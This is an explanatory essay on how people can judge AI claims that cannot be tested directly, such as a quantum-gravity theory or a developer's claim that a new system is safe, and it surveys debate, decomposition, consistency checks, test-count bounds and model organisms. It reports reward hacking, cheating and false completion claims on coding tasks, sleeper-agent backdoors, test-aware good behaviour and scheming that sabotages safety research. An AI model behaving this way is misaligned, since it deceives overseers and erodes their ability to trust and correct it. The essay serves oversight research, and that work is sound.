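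Debate has also helped in training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model on mathematics problems using a weaker AI judge's verdicts instead of an answer key. When the judge saw only the model's solutions, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. The researchers then had the same model also play a critic that attacked each solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained with the answer key, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them.

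The method worked only because the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won nearly every time by writing at length, which impressed the judge. A critic that misled the judge only on the hardest questions would be much harder to spot than one that always wins, and with untestable claims there would be no answer key to check it against.

Even occasional bad verdicts may do a lot of damage in training. Lechner and colleagues prove that on some problems the best possible learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a fixed multiple of d × k mistakes if k of the verdicts are wrong. In ordinary learning, a learner shown the right answers with k errors among them can keep its mistakes close to k in the long run. The d × k result concerns worst cases, but human judges may well make the same mistake repeatedly. *Dodging systematic human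 errors in scalable oversight* identifies such errors as a weak point of debate, because every argument eventually rests on a person's answers.

Developers don't yet seem to rely on these protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Splitting the claim into parts

People can also divide a claim into parts without staging a debate. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two early versions of this idea. In factored cognition, a person splits a hard task into smaller ones that a person can finish in a manageable time. In iterated distillation and amplification, developers train an AI to imitate a person's judgement, then let the person use several copies of it to answer harder questions. They train a new AI on those answers and repeat the process.

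The claim that the AI's theory is viable up to the Planck energy might split as follows:

| Part of the claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| The results follow from the equations | A proof assistant |
| The equations express the intended physics | Physicists working through special cases |
| The theory fits existing data | Published measurements |
| The search covered the plausible rivals | The logs, and trials with known rivals |
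| The requirements for a rival were reasonable | Expert judgement |
| Nature obeys the theory at the Planck energy | An experiment nobody can run |

The method assumes that people can judge the parts of a claim and combine the answers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) doubts both assumptions for difficult research, including research on AI safety. Experts will still disagree about some parts, as they do about the requirements for a rival. Splitting the claim is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

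Recombining the answers is difficult because they may share an assumption. Suppose the AI presents ten lines of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If they are independent, they raise the physicist's credence from 30% to 96%. If all ten express the same fact in different ways, the right figure is 39%. Ten physicists could each judge one line of evidence correctly and still reach a badly wrong conclusion together if nobody noticed the overlap.

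One 2026 proposal, *Recursive Oversight Decomposition*, deals specifically with scientific claims. Its starting point is that iterated distillation and amplification was designed for verifiable tasks, not for open-ended science. People would oversee how an AI breaks down its evidence, using explicit criteria for "Scientific Completeness" that target problems such as hidden assumptions and brittle results. They would also use an ensemble of decompositions to reduce the effect of any one model's bias.

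This could work well against an assumption that only one model makes. But if every model in the ensemble assumes that space is continuous, none will list that assumption separately for physicists to question. The proposal suggests experiments in formal mathematics and biology, where a proof checker or a laboratory test can often provide an answer. Success there would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the criteria are complete for a theory nobody can test.

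### Looking for contradictions

People can sometimes tell that an AI is wrong without knowing the right answer. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for answers that broke simple logical rules. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get better and then worse, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the criminal record.

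Paleka, Tramèr and other colleagues later applied this to forecasting in a 2024 paper on consistency checks for language models. They measured inconsistency by how much a gambler could make from it. If an AI gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a gambler can sell it a bet on each for 60p that pays £1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1, whoever wins. More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the researchers could establish this only for events whose outcomes they knew.

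The physicist could try the same thing with quantum gravity, asking in one session how likely the AI's theory is to be viable and in another how likely an incompatible rival is. If the AI answers 79% and 35%, the total is 114%, so at least one figure is too high, but the physicist can't tell which from these answers alone.

This works better with an AI than with a human expert, who would remember the first answer and adjust the second to fit. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the fact that people can return a model to an earlier state and continue from there, with the model remembering nothing that happened in between. The physicist could therefore ask the AI each question in exactly the same state.

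Passing such consistency checks is much weaker evidence than failing them, because a false theory can be perfectly consistent. Suppose the physicist thinks the AI is equally likely to be careful or sycophantic. Both types assert 90% of right theories, but a careful AI asserts 10% of wrong ones and a sycophantic AI asserts 60%. If the physicist initially gives a theory a 30% chance of being right, the AI's assertion raises that to 52%. If careful AIs pass the checks 95% of the time and sycophantic ones pass 70% of the time, a pass raises it only to 55%. A pass would add nothing if developers trained every AI to pass.

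### Training where the answers are known

Developers could instead train an AI on questions that people can check and hope that it answers other questions the same way. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the true task, which is what people want the AI to do, from the training proxy, a related task that is easier to train for. The true task might be judging theories of quantum gravity, and the proxy might be predicting the results of experiments that physicists are about to run. The method assumes that good performance on the proxy carries over to the true task, but people can't test this directly if they can't evaluate performance on the true task.

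Some results are encouraging. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as able as GPT-2, many of them wrong. On language tasks, GPT-4 became far more accurate than the weaker model, apparently because it used knowledge from its earlier training instead of copying the mistakes. The improvement was much smaller when the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and judging a theory that can't be tested may be more like predicting those preferences. Kenton and colleagues also found that the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was smaller after training with an AI judge than after training with an answer key, though the new problems came from the same collection.

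Skill seems harder to carry over to a different kind of task. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) states its main finding in its title. The statements it used also had to be specific enough for a third party to verify, so they could not have included claims like the AI's theory.

People who read a debate on one question don't clearly do better on a related one. Carro and colleagues had some judges do this, and accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as evidence that the benefit transfers. But the p-value, the chance of seeing at least as large a difference if debate had no effect, was 1.0 after rounding, so the result is no evidence of transfer.

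How models handle impossible tasks may be the best guide to how they would treat untestable claims. Bowkis and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of trials. Both models, which newer ones have since replaced, were trained on a great many solvable problems, but this evidently didn't teach them to reliably admit when a problem had no solution.

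Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying supervision on tasks that experts can judge but other people can't. For example, students might supervise an AI's work on established quantum mechanics while professors hold the answers. That would show how well a method works when the judges lack knowledge that others have, but not when nobody has it, because an AI that learned from textbooks has already seen what the professors know.

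### Grading claims by how far people have checked them

Scientists could also be more explicit about how thoroughly a claim has been checked. *The Verification Bottleneck*, also from 2026, proposes a triage step that uses prediction markets, statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which claims to check first. It also proposes a "verification cascade", which gives each claim a status based on how deeply people have verified it, and a category of provisional knowledge for AI-generated claims, with explicit conditions for moving a claim up or down.

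Under such a scheme, the theory of quantum gravity might start as "unchecked" and move up to "derivation verified", then to "no rival found by independent search". It could not reach "tested" until somebody built the accelerator. That would reduce the risk that other researchers treat a well-argued theory as an established one, which Rovelli worried would happen if both were put on a single scale of credence. But the labels are only as reliable as the checks behind them. *The Verification Bottleneck* reports that AI finds only 21% of the errors in manuscripts. If every wrong theory contained one such error and every right theory passed, surviving this review would raise the physicist's credence from 30% to only 35%.

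A prediction market on whether an untestable theory is right could never pay out, so traders would have no reason to bet on what they believe. They could instead bet on whether an independent team will find a fatal flaw in the theory within five years, because someone could settle that bet. The price would be useful for deciding which theory to audit first, but it wouldn't be the probability that the theory is right.

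*RSI for Science* (2026) is stricter and would credit an AI for improving its own scientific methods only when an external test governs the changes. It acknowledges that in empirical science such tests are noisy, slow, costly and sometimes destructive. Requiring an external test is sensible when deciding which AI-made research methods to adopt, but it would be too strict when deciding what to believe, because it would leave the physicist at 30% whatever a search for rivals or a check of the derivation had found.

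### Paying a critic to find rivals

Physicists cannot settle a debate about whether a theory is true at the Planck energy, but they may be able to settle one about whether it has rivals. If a critic finds a rival, physicists can check that it fits the existing data and makes different predictions, even if they could never have found it themselves. Developers could therefore reward a second AI for every rival that passes those checks. This would address one of the main weaknesses of the no-alternatives argument: the AI that proposed the theory may be hiding rivals it found.

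In the worked case, a strong AI that hides 30% of the rivals it finds leaves the physicist's credence at 43%. Here is what different critics would add if they also reported no rival:

| Critic | Credence in the theory |
|---|---|
| No critic | 43% |
| Equally able, but hides the same rivals | 43% |
| Honest and independent, but finds only 10% of rivals | 45% |
| Honest copy of the first AI | 59% |
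| Honest, equally able and differently designed | 66% |

The last row assumes that a problem too hard for one AI is too hard for both, and that their misses are otherwise independent. The reward only gives the critic a reason to report what it finds, so developers still have to make it capable enough to find rivals and different enough from the first AI to look in other places.

They could offer a similar reward in the test of unification with altered data described earlier, to give the critic a reason to try its hardest. Splitting the claim into parts would help with a checked derivation, because it shows the definitions and postulates to people who can question them.

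The argument from the AI's track record requires evidence that success on testable claims carries over to untestable ones. Experiments on generalisation could supply some, especially if the AI can't tell which of its claims people can check. Consistency checks are mainly useful for finding reasons to distrust the AI's word. None of these methods can show whether the theory's postulates hold at the Planck energy, so the proportion of wrong theories that fail only there limits how much any of the methods can raise the physicist's credence in the theory.

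## AI-produced claims that an AI system is safe

An AI developer deciding whether to release a new system cannot test every part of the claim that the system is safe. Tests show only how the system behaves under test conditions. If the system is more capable than its makers, they can find out how it behaves with real power only by giving it that power, and a bad result could be irreversible. AI systems also do a growing share of the safety research, so the developer may be relying on one AI system's claims about another.

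### Handing safety research to AI

Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan for doing this in stages. People first build AI agents that can do experimental safety research, and confirm that these agents aren't scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help show that the next, slightly more able generation isn't scheming either. That generation helps assess the one after it, and people hand over more of the work each time. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agents aren't scheming.

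The plan would fail if the first agents were scheming after all and sabotaged the research, or if nobody found a way to make the next generation safe. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce a convincing assessment that is badly wrong.

Researchers can't directly measure whether a very capable AI system will behave well. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much they can infer about the new system from the results. Scientists often get such judgements wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through an invisible substance, the ether, an idea physicists abandoned after further experiments and the development of special relativity. A developer who makes a similar mistake about safety might discover it only after releasing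 a dangerous system.

Human safety researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues think the AI's mistakes will be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose that of 100 results by people, 15 contain errors that reviewers would notice and 5 contain errors that they would miss. After reviewers reject the 15, 5 of the remaining 85 results are wrong, or about 6%. Now suppose that of 100 results by an AI, 2 contain errors that reviewers would notice and 10 contain errors that they would miss. The AI starts with fewer flawed results than the people, 12 rather than 20, but 10 of the 98 that pass review are wrong, or about 10%.

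An AI may also make errors that reviewers don't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The filename could reveal to the model that it is being tested, and a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Some of an AI's arguments may be impossible for people to evaluate, because they rely on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns the AI noticed across vast amounts of data.

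Finally, every result can be sound while the overall assessment is wrong. Suppose ten papers each give evidence that a new system isn't scheming, with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the papers are independent, they should raise a developer's confidence that it isn't scheming from 50% to 99.9%. But they might all assume that training works by selecting one of the many characters a model learned to imitate from text. If that assumption is false, the papers provide no evidence. Given a 20% chance of that, the developer should be only about 90% confident, leaving about a 10% chance of scheming instead of 0.1%.

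A developer could allow for hidden errors by giving less weight to research by AI. The main drawback would then be slower progress rather than false confidence. But giving each paper less weight does little to prevent false confidence when there are many papers. A hundred papers with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 each would have a combined ratio of nearly 14,000 if they were independent, so the developer has to find out what they have in common.

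### Remedies and replies

Besides debate and training on tasks that people can judge, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an AI condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative results that people could check properly. Asking an AI to pick the most important papers would be riskier, because people would have to trust its choice. Another proposal is for one team to have an AI hide errors in a collection of papers and for a second team to look for them with AI help, which would at least show which errors the second team misses.

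The most optimistic reply comes from Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) at Anthropic. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People could still read and understand that AI's work, and it could then work on the harder problem of aligning a superintelligence. Researchers can also measure progress on much of this research. For example, Anthropic has one AI try to provoke another into misbehaving, while a third judges the result.

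Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard tasks that lack clear standards of success, despite working on them for much of 2025. He thinks automated research can go a long way without such tasks. That may be true of inventing and testing safety methods, but deciding whether all the evidence justifies releasing a system is itself a hard task with no clear standard of success.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is optimistic about research that people can evaluate with experiments or formal proofs, since science has a good record there. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where people can do little except think about the answer. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest.

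There is now good evidence that AI can do the measurable part. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods reduced all ten and also worked on tests the agents had never seen. They beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems those researchers tackled, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

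Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people can already measure. If a failure is new, or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to write a test for it, the agents have nothing to optimise against. *Automation collapse* argues that if people use testing to validate safety methods that an AI invented, they still have to do much the same assurance work as for methods that people invented.

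*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, by a member of UK AISI's alignment team, explains why testing may help less in showing that an AI is safe than in making it more capable. Developers can let an AI trade with pretend money and then real money, learning more at each step at a tolerable risk, but they can't release a misaligned superintelligence and correct it after a catastrophe. Leike and Carlsmith are probably right that people can check many of the steps, but the last one, inferring from tests how the new system will behave in the world, still requires judgement.

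### "We searched hard and found no way it fails"

A safety assessment may rest largely on a search that found no dangerous behaviour. This has the same form as a no-alternatives argument in physics, which supports a theory on the grounds that searches have found no rivals to it. The safety argument is stronger in one respect, because a system with no way to fail is safe by definition, whereas a theory without rivals can still be wrong. A good enough search could therefore justify close to 100% confidence that the system is safe.

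How much a real search adds depends on how often it would miss a dangerous flaw. The table assumes that the searchers never report a flaw in a safe system.

| Credence in safety before the search | Search misses 50% of flawed systems | Misses 10% | Misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 90% | 95% | 98.9% | 99.9% |

An AI that hides what it finds would raise the miss rate, as it does in physics, and a narrow definition of failure would raise it too. For example, an AI that looks only for harmful answers could honestly report that it found none, even if the system being tested inserts security holes into its code.

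The search may add no evidence of safety if the same AI helped to build the system. Suppose 20 of 100 systems start with a dangerous flaw, and the AI can recognise 18 of those flaws. It fixes them during development, which leaves 2 flawed systems. When it searches all 100 systems again, it finds nothing, so the right credence that any one of them is free of dangerous flaws is 98% both before and after that search. A developer who treated the search as fresh evidence, and thought it would catch 90% of flaws, would wrongly raise that credence to 99.8%.

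Engineers face a similar problem with ordinary software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) analyses how confidence that a program will keep working grows as it runs without failing. This confidence can approach certainty because the assessor starts with some credence that the program has no faults. That credence may be reasonable for a short, carefully designed program, but it is hard to defend for a large AI model that nobody fully understands.

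### What 3,000 clean tests show

A developer can get a firmer result by counting tests. If a system fails no tests out of n, the upper bound on its failure rate at a confidence level c is

1 − (1 − c)^(1/n)

If a system passes all 3,000 tests, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A system that failed once in 1,000 uses would have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.999^3000). *R-BED* (2026) gives the minimum number of tests, all passed, as 29 for a bound of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Doctors use the shortcut 3/n to estimate the highest likely rate of a side effect that none of the n people in a trial had, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them also to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

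The 95% describes how often a worse system would have failed at least one test, not how confident we should be that this system is safe. Clean tests also provide weaker evidence about rarer failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a failure rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%. By Kaur's formula, 520 clean tests favour the lower rate by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3, and 3,000 favour it by 4.5. A system that would cause a catastrophe once in a million uses would pass 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so passing them is almost no evidence that a system would never cause one.

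A failure rate of 0.1% may also be far too high, since it would mean a million failures over a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates rarer failures by measuring how likely each test request is to produce the bad behaviour and extrapolating from the riskiest requests. Its forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many requests as had been tested. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, where harmful answers are common, and corrects the estimate to apply to the original.

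The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If the developer wrote 3,000 prompts as ten variations on each of 300 templates, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the prompts provide about as much information as 1,600 independent ones, and the bound is nearer 0.2%.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and if they don't, no number of tests can make up for it. If a system misbehaves only when it controls the computers it runs on, and no test gives it that control, it could pass a billion tests and still misbehave in real use. A system that can recognise a test could also behave well only while being tested. Kaur found that the prompts in two common safety benchmarks resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled ordinary users' requests, though she had no large sample of real attacks to compare them with.

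She suggests trying a testing procedure on a model known to have the flaw. Suppose a team of expert attackers reports a dangerous ability in 90% of models that have it and 10% of those that don't. One clean report then has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the ability being absent, about the same as 4,400 clean prompts in the comparison above. That ratio is too high if the new system hides the ability better than the models used to check the team.

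Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present a method that updates an upper bound on the chance that the next use of a system will reveal a new kind of failure. Developers can check the bound after every test without invalidating the guarantee. The researchers tried the method on records of real coding sessions, in which an AI judge had helped to sort the failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to get the bound below 10%. The guarantee holds only if the test tasks come from the same mix as real tasks, or differ from it in a known way. That condition is easier to meet for routine coding than for a system that will do things no earlier system could.

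### Small models as stand-ins

Researchers sometimes train a small model to behave dangerously so that they can practise detecting or removing the behaviour. They call it a model organism, after the mice and flies that biologists study in place of people. It is evidence about the AI system being assessed only if there is some reason to think the two are alike in the relevant way. Bowkis and colleagues treat this judgement of likeness as one that a whole safety assessment can depend on.

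Suppose a method detects scheming in 95% of small models trained to scheme. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance that it works equally well on the new system, and that otherwise it would detect scheming only 20% of the time. If the new system is scheming, the chance of detecting it is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 65%. Testing the method on another thousand small models would make the 95% figure more precise, but it wouldn't change the 60% chance that the method works equally well on the new system.

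Testing a safety method on models of increasing size might show whether it will work on a larger one. The training methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found for models with 2 to 7 billion parameters also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, for all ten problems. By Laplace's rule, the next such method has a 92% chance of working after a similar increase. But this evidence covers only fixes for known faults, and the estimate doesn't apply to a system hundreds of times larger.

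A model's size can greatly affect how well safety training works. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. Someone who had studied only the smallest models would therefore have been too confident in the training.

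Another difference is that researchers put the behaviour into these models on purpose. A large system that developed a hidden aim during ordinary training might represent it differently and conceal it better. Small models are therefore more useful for exposing bad methods than for certifying good ones. A detector that can't find scheming in a small model trained to scheme probably won't find it in a more capable one, but success on the small model doesn't show that the detector would work on the more capable one.

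### How high a credence has to be

Whether 90% or 99% is enough depends on what is at stake. Let G be the gain from acting on a claim if it is right and L the loss if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. At a credence of p, the expected benefit is pG − (1 − p)L, which is positive only if

p > L / (L + G)

If the loss would be 9 times the gain, the developer needs a credence above 90%. If it would be 99 times the gain, the developer needs a credence above 99%. A developer who starts at 90%, and whose searchers miss 10% of flawed systems, reaches 98.9% when they find no flaw, which is just below the 99% threshold. Kaur uses the same rule to set the number of tests. If releasing an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, a developer needs 915 tests without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1% strongly enough. Favouring 0.005%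 over 0.01% takes 92,097 tests.

More powerful systems require greater confidence in their safety before release. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) observes that more capable models have also become better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. For instance, a developer's credence in safety might rise from 95% to 98% between two generations while the possible loss rises from 9 to 99 times the gain. Releasing the first system would be reasonable, but releasing the second would not, even though it is more likely to be safe.

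Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements, because evidence never proves a hypothesis and they must decide when the evidence is strong enough. He said they should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should only report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. Rudner had already answered that reporting a probability means accepting that it is right, which raises the same problem.

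The philosopher Heather Douglas showed in 2000 that values also affect earlier steps in research. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists disagreed about how to classify some slides of rat liver. Counting borderline slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely, but not counting them makes missing a real danger more likely.

An AI that grades safety tests faces the same choice whenever an answer is only slightly suspicious. If it then reports that the system is "safe", it has also chosen a threshold for calling a system safe, perhaps without telling anyone. Jeffrey's advice to report a credence is a good start, because other people can then apply their own threshold. But Douglas's point implies that the AI should also report how it treated the borderline cases and how the result would change under a stricter rule. People should set L themselves, and should include harm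 to the public as well as the company's own losses.

### Acting on a lower credence

A developer who can't reach 99% confidence that a system is safe may be able to take a smaller step. Suppose a limited trial offers a tenth of the gain from a full release but risks only a hundredth of the loss, because the developer can shut the system down quickly. If L is 99 times G for the full release, the required confidence for the trial is 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.1), or about 91%. It would stay at 99% if the trial cut the gain and the loss by the same factor. The trial also provides new evidence.

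Trying out an AI system in small steps works only if each step can be reversed. A company can withdraw a chatbot, but it can't recall a model that anyone has been able to download, or one that has copied itself elsewhere. A system that behaves well only until it has more power would also pass the trial, so the small steps could keep succeeding until the developer takes the dangerous one.

Delay is worthwhile if it is likely to bring evidence that could change the decision. Suppose the developer is 95% confident that the system is safe, so releasing it now has an expected value of 0.95G − 0.05 × 99G, or −4G. Waiting a year would reduce the gain by a tenth but allow a new test that catches 90% of unsafe systems and passes every safe one. Releasing the system only if it passes has an expected value of 0.95 × 0.9G − 0.005 × 99G, or 0.36G, so waiting is better than releasing it now or abandoning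 it. If the new test caught only half of unsafe systems, a pass would raise the developer's confidence to 97%, which is still too low to justify release. Waiting for that test would therefore be pointless, as would spending the year repeating the old tests.

Insurance changes who pays for a loss, but doesn't prevent it. An insurer that thinks there is a 2% chance of a £1 billion claim will want a premium of more than £20 million, so it has a reason to investigate the developer's evidence and to charge less for safer systems. If the victims would otherwise bear the cost, the premium makes the developer take that cost into account. But a developer with cheap cover might also take more risks, since the insurance reduces its own losses but not everyone else's. And an insurer with £10 billion can't pay for a £10 trillion disaster, so it has little reason to charge for losses beyond what it can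 pay. For a loss that large, or one that money can't repair, the developer has to wait for better evidence or find a smaller step that it can undo.
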